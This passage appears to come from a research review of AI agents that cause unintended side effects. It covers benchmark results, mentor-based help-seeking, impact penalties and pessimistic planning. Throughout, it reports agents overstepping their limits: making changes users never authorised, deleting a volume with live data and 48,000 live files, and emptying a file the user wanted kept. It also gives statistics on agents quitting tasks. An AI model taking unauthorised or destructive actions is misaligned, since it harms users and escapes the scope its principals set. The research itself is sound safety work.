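| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 tasks, 11 models | Any change that the user hasn't authorised | 15.2% |
| *SNARE* | 10,000 runs, 20 combinations of agent and model | Doing the task plus something unauthorised | 19.5% |
| Ji and colleagues | 2,208 prompts, 5 combinations of agent and model | Changing the wrong object, or more than necessary | 27–46% |
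| Chen and colleagues | 150 tasks, 4 models | Completing the task and causing one particular harm | 58.2% |

These rates differ mainly because the researchers made the tasks differently. Chen and colleagues started from 200 ordinary programming tasks. One language model made a small change to each request and wrote a test for a particular harm, and another model then attempted the task. If it did the task without causing the harm, the first model revised the request, up to five attempts in all. From the 1,046 requests that eventually produced harm, the researchers kept the 150 that scored best for quality and gave them to four stronger models. Every request in the set had already led at least one agent to cause harm, so the 58.2% rate does not measure how often agents do damage in ordinary use. People who checked a sample of 25 judged 84% to be valid examples of unintended harm.

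The office tasks are closer to daily work, but also contain deliberate traps. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a "Q3 Plan", and Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but on such tasks they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% on the remaining tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether an agent exceeded its authority, not how much harm resulted, so an unrequested comment on a ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

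### How much of this is failed prediction?

Most of these failures seem to have little to do with predicting effects. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again on a second run. The agent empties the first file after copying it. This works, and the agent meant the command to empty the file. It evidently didn't know, or didn't consider, that the user wanted to keep the original. A perfect reward function would have prevented this harm.

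The same is true of Alice's emails. The model can predict what forwarding an email will do, but it can't identify which email the user means.

An experiment by Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, supports this reading. They gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that were the same except that one version of the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. With that statement, the agent never exceeded its task. Without it, the agent did so in 17.1% of cases. The statement told the agent nothing new about files or commands, so the agent must have been able to avoid the unwanted actions all along. What it lacked was information about what the user would accept. (Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given such a statement simply match its wording, so the 0% may flatter them.)

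The best hints of unforeseen effects come from a study by Ji and colleagues, who wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action and identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. When agents acted on requests that identified the object exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions of the object, this fell to 8.6%. The drop again mostly reflects uncertainty about what the user meant.

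Agents also went beyond the necessary scope more often when a task involved machinery that many services share, such as traffic routing or alerts (60% to 77% of runs), than when it involved a single object, such as an old build file (at most 38%). Ji and colleagues explain that changing a shared mechanism affects more than the object named in the request. An agent can easily miss such indirect effects, although these agents may have foreseen them and gone ahead anyway. The 77% figure comes from a small group of tasks, so it is only a rough guide.

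Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of requests) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed its risks would have acted much less often when a mistake could spread.

This is fairly strong evidence that the agents in the study were not careful on their own. Only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that looked around would have found the same files in both versions. Two conditions partly excuse the agents: they ran in a mode that never asks for confirmation, and most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

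### Whether stronger models do better

If capable agents become careful by themselves, stronger models should cause fewer of these failures. Two of the studies allow a comparison between models from the same company:

| Study | Weaker or older model | Failures | Stronger or newer model | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | GPT-5.4-mini | 17.4% | GPT-5.4 | 7.5% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% |
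| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.0% | Claude Opus 5 | 56.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5-Pro | 53.7% | GPT-5.6-Sol | 50.7% |

The stronger model usually does better, but Claude Opus 4.6 does slightly worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the difference between the last two GPT models is small enough to be due to chance. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage over Gemini 3 Flash may come from completing fewer of the office tasks (85.6% versus 95.5%).

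An agent's skill at a task is a poor guide to how safely it does it. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88% of the office tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, more than three times as often as GPT-5.4. The four models Chen and colleagues tested completed 95.1% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. Crane likewise stresses that his agent ran on what he considered the best model on sale.

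This is probably partly because a stronger model is better at predicting what its actions will do, but still can't deduce which of two emails the user means. It can notice that there are two and ask. Whether it asks depends partly on how its developers trained it and what they rewarded.

### What a perfect reward function would have changed

No deployed agent has a perfect reward function. Developers train language models with imperfect scores, and users then give the models short instructions that leave out most of what the users care about. Someone who thinks a perfect reward function is enough can therefore blame almost any accident on the goal, and most of the failures in these studies do seem to result from a flawed goal. Because the agents lack a perfect reward function, the studies can't show how a well-informed agent with the right goal would behave.

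The evidence is more informative about what capable agents know. If the accounts of PocketOS and the 48,000 files are accurate, agents with a lot of general knowledge were wrong about the particular volume or folder they acted on, and they did not make a simple check that would have corrected them. A perfect reward function might have made them check, but only if they thought they might be wrong.

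Researchers could separate failures of prediction from failures of the goal by adding one sentence to the prompt for a task on which an agent does damage. The sentence would state either an effect, for example that the volume also holds the live data, or a preference, for example that the user wants to keep the live data. If only stating the effect prevented the damage, the agent probably hadn't foreseen it. If stating the preference was enough, the agent either already knew the effect or had a reason to find out. Qu and colleagues' paired prompts are close to the preference version. The effect version is harder to design because mentioning an effect also hints that someone cares about it, so the researchers would have to mention some harmless effects as well.

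## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The agent at PocketOS might not have deleted the volume if someone had told it that the volume also held the live data. Researchers can put this information in a prompt because they already know what the action will do. In ordinary use, the agent has to notice that it lacks the information and ask for it.

An agent with a mentor can escape the deadlock in the Heaven or Hell problem by asking which action the mentor would take, taking it, and never trying the other. The hard part is deciding when to ask. If the agent always asks, the mentor does all the work, but if it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the trouble, it will fail to ask when a false belief makes it confident.

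### Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask because a situation is new to it, whether or not it suspects any danger. They describe each situation by $n$ numbers, so that every situation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space and similar situations lie close together. The agent starts without any knowledge of its environment, which may contain traps, and nobody resets it after a mistake. At each step it does the following:

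1. It observes its situation.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm, the default learner, proposes an action by predicting from earlier answers what the mentor would do.
3. The agent goes through the unfamiliar situations in which it has asked for help before. It picks out those in which the mentor chose the action it is now considering, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If that distance is no more than a threshold ε, it takes the proposed action.
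5. If the distance is larger, or there is no such situation, it asks. It then does what the mentor would do and stores the situation with the answer.

The agent also asks for help on some randomly chosen steps, to give the default learner more answers to learn from. If the situation is familiar, the agent still takes the proposed action, so the answer can improve later predictions but can't prevent a mistake on that step.

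Step 3 checks the action as well as the place. Suppose the robot has asked its owners for advice in the hall many times, and they have always chosen cleaning. Although the hall is familiar, the robot asks again if the default learner proposes rolling on, because it has no record of the owners choosing that action in a similar situation.

The method depends on an assumption called local generalization, which says that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the action the mentor would take there. For any two situations $s$ and $s'$, the assumption is that

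$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The constant $L$ measures how quickly advice loses its value as the distance between situations grows. If $L$ is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, using the advice from one in the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Under this assumption and some standard ones from learning theory, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, so it does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

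In this model, the agent never sees its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its behaviour would be the same whatever the reward function was, so a perfect reward function is neither necessary for the guarantee nor helpful in achieving it. The mentor's choices already reflect both which outcomes are valuable and what each action leads to, and the agent can copy them without knowing the reasons.

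### What the guarantee requires

Over $T$ steps, if we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions are both

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average per step. The threshold is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, so the agent is stricter about what counts as familiar when it has to survive for longer. For a million steps, the figures are:

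| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Threshold ε | Average regret, and share of steps with a question | Steps needed to bring both down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The 3% comes from multiplying the number of mistakes by the risk each one adds. With $n$ = 1, the default learner makes about 32 wrong predictions in a million steps. The familiarity check limits the risk of catastrophe added by each one to 0.1% (with $L$ at 1), for a total of about 3%. The agent can lose all the remaining reward in a catastrophe, so the average regret may also be about 3%. With $n$ = 10, the default learner makes only about two mistakes, but each can add 28% to the risk.

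The bounds get worse in spaces with many dimensions, because even a lot of advice covers little of such a large space. Plaut and colleagues say that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They suggest giving the agent earlier examples so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

The mentor's behaviour also has to follow a pattern that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Finally, the agent has to measure distances between situations exactly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

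### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a similar result for simpler worlds, with a finite number of situations and actions. Her agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation.

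Like the Thompson Sampling Agent, this agent plans as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true. Before it acts, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under *every* hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates, meaning the advisor acts in its place while it watches.

Suppose the robot in the hall has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the far door leads to the kitchen and the owners roll on half the time. In the other, it leads to the cellar and they never roll on. The robot would like to roll on, but the owners wouldn't do so under the second hypothesis, so it delegates. If the owners clean the hall five times in a row, the probability of the kitchen hypothesis falls from 50% to about 3%, because if it were true, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of those five choices. The robot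 is now almost certain that the door leads to the cellar, without anyone having opened it.

Because the advisor sometimes acts optimally, Kosoy can compare the agent with the best possible policy, not just with the advisor. For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the bounds are roughly 3% average regret and 32 delegations, again ignoring constants. But the constants include the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, which multiplies both bounds by 1,000 when there are 100 hypotheses. The regret bound is then too large to be informative unless the agent plans much further ahead.

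The list of hypotheses also has to include the true world. The original robot didn't consider the possibility of a cellar, so in all its hypotheses the owners would roll through the door now and then, and it would follow without asking. Plaut and colleagues' rule might still stop it, because the robot would only have to notice that the hall was new.

### Asking when there is much to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose in place of an asymptotically optimal one, considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It also has a set of hypotheses about how its mentor behaves. It decides whether to hand over to the mentor by estimating how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor for a while. The measure is the information gain,

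$$\sum_{w} P_{\text{after}}(w)\,\log_2\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w)}{P_{\text{before}}(w)}$$

where each $w$ combines a possible world with a possible mentor. If Mentee starts with two equally likely possibilities and learns which is true, it gains 1 bit. If it was already 99% sure of the true one, it gains only about 0.014 bits. The more information it expects, the more likely it is to defer. The rest of the time it chooses whatever maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs.

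Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor goes to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor would. However, as with asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares the two from Mentee's current position, so it is weaker than a bound on regret.

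Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested in a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave 1 point with 75% probability, and each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser it had found. It deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

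This is a good result for such a weak mentor, but the world was small and Mentee knew in advance that each cell was either empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Cohen and colleagues stress that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalize badly and walk into a trap.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds covered | Infinitely many situations, if advice carries over to similar ones | Finitely many situations and hypotheses | Any world a program could simulate |
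| When the agent asks | No similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action | The advisor might not take the action under some live hypothesis | It expects to learn a lot by watching |
| What the guarantee compares it with | The mentor, from the start | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the agent's present position |

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still dodging enemies competently.

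CoinRun is a clear test of whether an agent can recognise a new situation, which an agent must also do before it can ask about unforeseen effects. It is outside the dispute over perfect reward functions, though, because the agent had learned the wrong goal.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), the mentor is a second agent trained on levels where the coin is placed randomly. The first agent asks the mentor for an action when it seems unsure. For example, it might ask when the probability of its most likely action is lower than in 80% of its training steps. Every version of this rule did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely.

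Plaut summarises a larger experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. They compared several rules for when to ask with a baseline that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most probable action has too low a probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step.

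More elaborate detectors did no better than the baseline. One used an ensemble, and others used SVDD, a technique for recognising data unlike the training data. Plaut suspects that these methods failed because researchers usually develop them for bigger changes than a change in the position of a small yellow object.

The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level for longer. An agent that asks with 1% probability at each step has a 26% chance of asking at least once in a level that takes 30 steps, and a 95% chance in one that takes 300. Plaut notes that this helps only because running to the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent, waiting to see whether things went wrong would be useless. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

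CoinRun itself has an easier solution. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. But designers must know that the coin's position matters before they can vary it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) searches automatically for informative levels like these, and suggests asking for help as a possible alternative when none are available before deployment.

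### Language models that can quit

Language models have some ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong. Plaut describes a study of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, which compared the probability a model gave its chosen answer with whether the answer was right. In models that developers had tuned for chat, these probabilities were inaccurate, but they were usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, especially in more capable models. This difference is enough for deciding when to ask for help. For example, if a model gave 90% to all its correct answers and 80% to all its wrong ones, asking below 85% would catch every mistake, even though neither figure would match how often those answers were right.

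In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of caution in agents that use tools. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated systems such as banks, door locks and medical records. The requests were harmless but left out important details, and the researchers designed the simulation to make failure more likely. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and an agent that doesn't clarify the request may let in the wrong person.

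Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with standard instructions, with an added sentence saying it could quit at any time, and with detailed instructions on when it must quit. The detailed version required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or the situation, or didn't know enough to judge what its actions might do. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. These are some of the results for the detailed version:

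| Model | Safety, standard | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, standard | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude remained about as helpful even though it quit nearly three quarters of its tasks. Its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and Bonagiri and colleagues think the agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway.

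Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the small gain to a "compulsion to act". Many of the models could recognise a risky task but didn't stop until someone told them to, which is evidence against the view that a capable agent will be careful unprompted, at least for these models. GPT-5's results give that view some support, because it was much safer than the others under the standard instructions and improved further while quitting only 12% of tasks.

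Plaut, who worked on the study, acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful. The study also used a single set of tasks, all of them risky, so we don't know how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a safe job. And many of the tasks, like the one about Alice Smith, depend on what the user wants rather than on what an action will do.

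### Dangers that look familiar

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations is not protected from dangers that look familiar. The hall of the new house may closely resemble the hall of the flat where the robot learned to roll on. If someone advised it to roll on in the flat, the robot finds that similar example in step 3, takes the proposed action and ends up in the cellar. The coding agent that followed hidden links and deleted 48,000 live files was presumably also doing a familiar job when it cleared out an old test folder.

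Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would put such situations far apart. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a description that records only the size breaks the assumption, while a better one would treat the two spots as different. The agent needs to be able to tell how unfamiliar a situation is, but it doesn't need to have this description itself.

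This reply defends the theorem, but in practice someone or something must still know that 3 mm matters, or which building the hall is in. Leaving out such details makes dangers look familiar, but designers can't solve this by describing everything, because every added detail raises $n$, and with too many, everything looks new. In the earlier table, going from one number to ten raises the share of steps with a question from 3% to 53%. Plaut also concedes that measures of similarity work poorly for near misses. For example, a car that stops a few inches short of another is in almost the same position as one that crashes into it.

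I think this is the more serious limit on asking for help, because many unforeseen effects come from details that nobody thought to record. A learned measure of similarity may pick up more of these details than a list written by designers, but the detectors' failure to help when the coin moved is not encouraging.

### When the mentor doesn't know either

The mentor may be as ignorant as the agent. In 1930, an agent unsure about filling a refrigerator with CFCs could have asked Thomas Midgley, who would have told it to go ahead. The agent would then have helped deplete the ozone layer, but its regret would have been zero because regret compares the agent with its mentor.

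Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is that a mentor can avoid a danger without recognising it. In a complicated environment, a person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions because it is too long and strange to occur to them. The same person might approve the sequence if the agent proposed it. So it is often safer for the agent to ask "What would you do?" than "May I do this?" Cohen and colleagues prefer giving the mentor a veto if the mentor can reliably spot risky actions, because a veto interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

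An agent that only does what its mentor would do rarely takes an action no one has tried before, so it makes few discoveries. Mentee can outperform its mentor, but only by behaving in ways the mentor hasn't shown it, where the mentor's habits no longer protect it.

Even a mentor who knows the answer may be too busy or too slow to give it, which is also a problem with constant supervision. Plaut would not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial human supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead others to do so anyway. He suggests that an agent waiting for an answer should do nothing or follow a fallback policy known to be safe.

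## Building caution into the agent

An agent whose mentor is busy, or knows no more than it does, has to be careful by itself. Designers can encourage this by changing how the agent scores its options, so that it gives up some reward for safety. Most of these methods come from people worried about imperfect reward functions. A method that only fills gaps in the reward adds nothing to a perfect one, so these methods matter to the dispute only if they also protect against effects the agent doesn't foresee.

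### Charging for lost options

An impact penalty takes points off the reward when the agent changes the world more than its task needs. The designers don't have to list the vase, the socket and the walls, because the penalty uses a general measure of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations the agent can no longer reach:

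$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the situation after the action, and the baseline $s'$ is what the situation would have been without it. $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach $x$ and 0 if it can't. The agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is a weight the designers choose.

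Suppose a crate stands in the middle of a room of three cells by three. The robot can push the crate but not pull it, so it can never move the crate away from a wall. If we count only the positions of the crate, the penalties are:

| Where the crate ends up | Positions it can still reach | Positions lost | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, where it started | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
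| Corner | 1 | 8 | 0.89 |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* included a larger puzzle of this kind. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses, the agent scores 45 points for a quick route that leaves the box in a corner and 43 for a detour that doesn't. The designers' hidden score for the quick route is only 35. If we apply the visible points to the small room, and the detour leaves the crate against a wall, a weight of 30 reduces the quick route to about 18 points and the detour to 23, so the robot takes the detour. Any weight above 9 makes the detour score higher than the quick route. Above about 64, even the detour scores below zero, and the robot leaves the crate alone.

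A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot can restore the original situation. It would penalize pushing the box against the wall and pushing it into the corner equally, because neither move can be undone. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with the graded penalty avoided it.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues use, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

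$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{wait})\big|$$

This is the agent's reward after the penalty. It uses $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which may be unrelated to the task. $Q_i$ is the action value for one of them, and "wait" means doing nothing. With nine auxiliary goals, one for getting the crate to each cell, and no discounting, this formula gives the same penalties as the table. In general it also penalizes the agent for gaining abilities. That can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it may also hinder useful changes.

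The choice of baseline also matters. The first two examples below come from experiments, and the last is hypothetical:

| What the penalty compares the present with | Situation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person | The agent takes the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls | The agent collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all |
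| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | A car is on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing | The agent may spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway |

### Results in SafeLife

In 2019, *SafeLife 1.0* noted that impact penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues tried one in SafeLife the following year. SafeLife is a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells, but its reward does not depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns in its way.

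The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent has acted with those that would have existed without it. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) gives an example with seven green cells, in which an agent that destroys one small pattern scores 4/7. An agent that disturbed none of the cells would score 0, and one that destroyed them all would score 1.

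Turner and colleagues' agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to summarise each view of the game as a single number. Making this number large became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how to pursue it, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The results compare it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

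| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This is a surprisingly good result for a goal that nobody chose for its usefulness. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But they tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. They also warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Burden and colleagues later found no simple relationship between an agent's capability and the side effects it causes in SafeLife.

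*RLVP* (2026) penalised agents based on language models for breaking named rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and reading something before changing it. Agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every episode of some simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero, and the agents took about as many actions as before. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to roughly a sixth, although the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without it.

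These rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, but some of them can reveal effects that nobody foresaw. The robot in the hall expected to lose 1.8 points by looking through the door first. A penalty of 2 points for using an unfamiliar door without looking would have made it look, even though the robot was certain that the kitchen was there. The designers would have needed to know only that an unfamiliar door can lead to something unexpected.

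### Losses that the agent doesn't predict

A general impact penalty doesn't have this advantage, because the agent calculates it from its own estimates, and if those are wrong, the penalty is wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues' agents use the moves they have already made to estimate which states are reachable, and Turner and colleagues' agent uses action values it has learned.

In the three-room house, a robot in the hall can reach two rooms, the hall and the cellar. A robot in the cellar can reach only the cellar. Going through the door therefore cuts off access to one of the three rooms, so the true penalty is one third before weighting. But the robot believes that the door leads to the kitchen and that it can return, so it calculates a penalty of zero, and increasing the weight makes no difference.

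Supporters of impact penalties can reply that penalising the loss of options can prevent harms that nobody specified. Suppose a robot considers cementing over a cellar drain to make the floor easier to clean. It correctly predicts that it won't be able to reopen the drain, but its model gives a flood zero probability. Even a perfect reward function gives it no reason to hesitate, because it expects nothing bad to happen. An impact penalty counts the loss of the drain itself, and so may stop the robot from causing damage it hasn't foreseen.

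So an impact penalty can help an agent with a perfect reward function, but only if the agent foresees losing some of its own options, even if it doesn't foresee the harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that such methods protect what the agent can do in future, which isn't necessarily what matters to other people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects may not change the agent's auxiliary values. For example, a refrigerator-filling machine could have released CFCs for decades without losing any of its own options.

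### Planning for the worst plausible world

Pessimistic planning changes how the agent uses its beliefs. An ordinary agent averages over its world models, whereas a pessimistic one chooses the plan whose worst result is best. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealized version that works like this:

1. The agent ranks its world models from most to least probable.
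2. It takes models from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts.
4. It follows the plan for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose an agent has three world models and must choose between a novel action and a safe one worth 0.6 in every model:

| World model | Probability | Value of the novel action | Value of the safe action |
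|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 8% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

The novel action is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.972 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β at 95%, a pessimistic agent considers models A and B, which together have 98% of the probability. Its worst case is 0.9, so it also takes the novel action. With β at 99%, it must also consider model C, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it chooses the safe action.

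The agent that refuses gives up an average of 0.372 by its own probabilities. Refusing is worthwhile only if the true probability of C is above about 40%, roughly twenty times what the agent believes. If the reward function is perfect and the probabilities are right, the ordinary agent makes the better choice, so what pessimism protects against is wrong probabilities.

If a hazard appears in none of the three models, the ordinary agent and both pessimists will fail to take it into account. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by giving their agent an enormous range of models, which must include the true world. The range could be, for example, every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory.

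For any event $E$ that a program can recognise within related limits, the range includes a world $\mu_E$ that matches the true world μ until $E$ happens and gives no reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so experience can't make $\mu_E$ less likely relative to μ. If β is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or lets its mentor decide.

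Leike and Hutter used a similar imaginary hell to show how a bad prior can paralyse an agent. Here the agent has one for every possible unprecedented event, and the fear makes it respect precedent. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is how likely $\mu_E$ is by comparison. Suppose both are 1%. A threshold of 99% then guarantees nothing. To bring the risk down to 1%, the designers would have to set β to 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that watching the mentor for a while at the start could raise $w(\mu)$ considerably.

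This protection covers even disasters that nobody has described or would immediately recognise, so it is the most direct answer to unforeseen effects among these methods. But nobody can run the agent, because its calculations are intractable for any rich set of models. A practical version would need a much shorter list of models, which could leave out the hazard.

The agent also avoids good events that have never happened before, because the theorem applies to a first cure as much as to a first explosion. But Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and it can do better. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

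### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has nobody to ask for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either follows a policy that works well in familiar conditions or abstains, which is always worth 0 points. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but can lose any number of points. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what the policy would have scored.

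As in Plaut's work on mentors, similar situations have similar results, and distance from a familiar starting point measures how strange a situation is. The method is roughly as follows:

- The agent draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of ln $T$ if it has to act for $T$ rounds, and abstains from everything outside it.
- It divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that doing so is harmful.

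For a million rounds, the region's radius is about 14. If the reward falls by at most 1 point per unit of distance, an experiment in the region can lose at most about 14 points, a loss the agent can tolerate. The agent doesn't need to predict what the policy will do, so the method gives some protection against unforeseen effects.

Liaw and Plaut show that some caution of this sort is necessary. If extremely strange situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that caution has drawbacks. If every situation is very strange, the agent can't learn safely whether acting would have been good, and no method keeps its average regret per round close to zero. In milder conditions, if 1% of a million situations fall outside the trusted region and acting would have earned a point in each of those, an agent that abstains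 misses out on 10,000 points.

The guarantee depends on a smooth environment, so it would not cover the top of the cellar steps. Abstaining must also be safe, which it isn't for a car in moving traffic. Finally, Liaw and Plaut point out that every error in their model becomes tolerable if the agent acts for long enough. That isn't true of a trap, where the loss grows with time.

### A forecaster that doesn't act

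In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would explain data and answer questions without acting in the world or pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty to reduce the risk of overconfident predictions.

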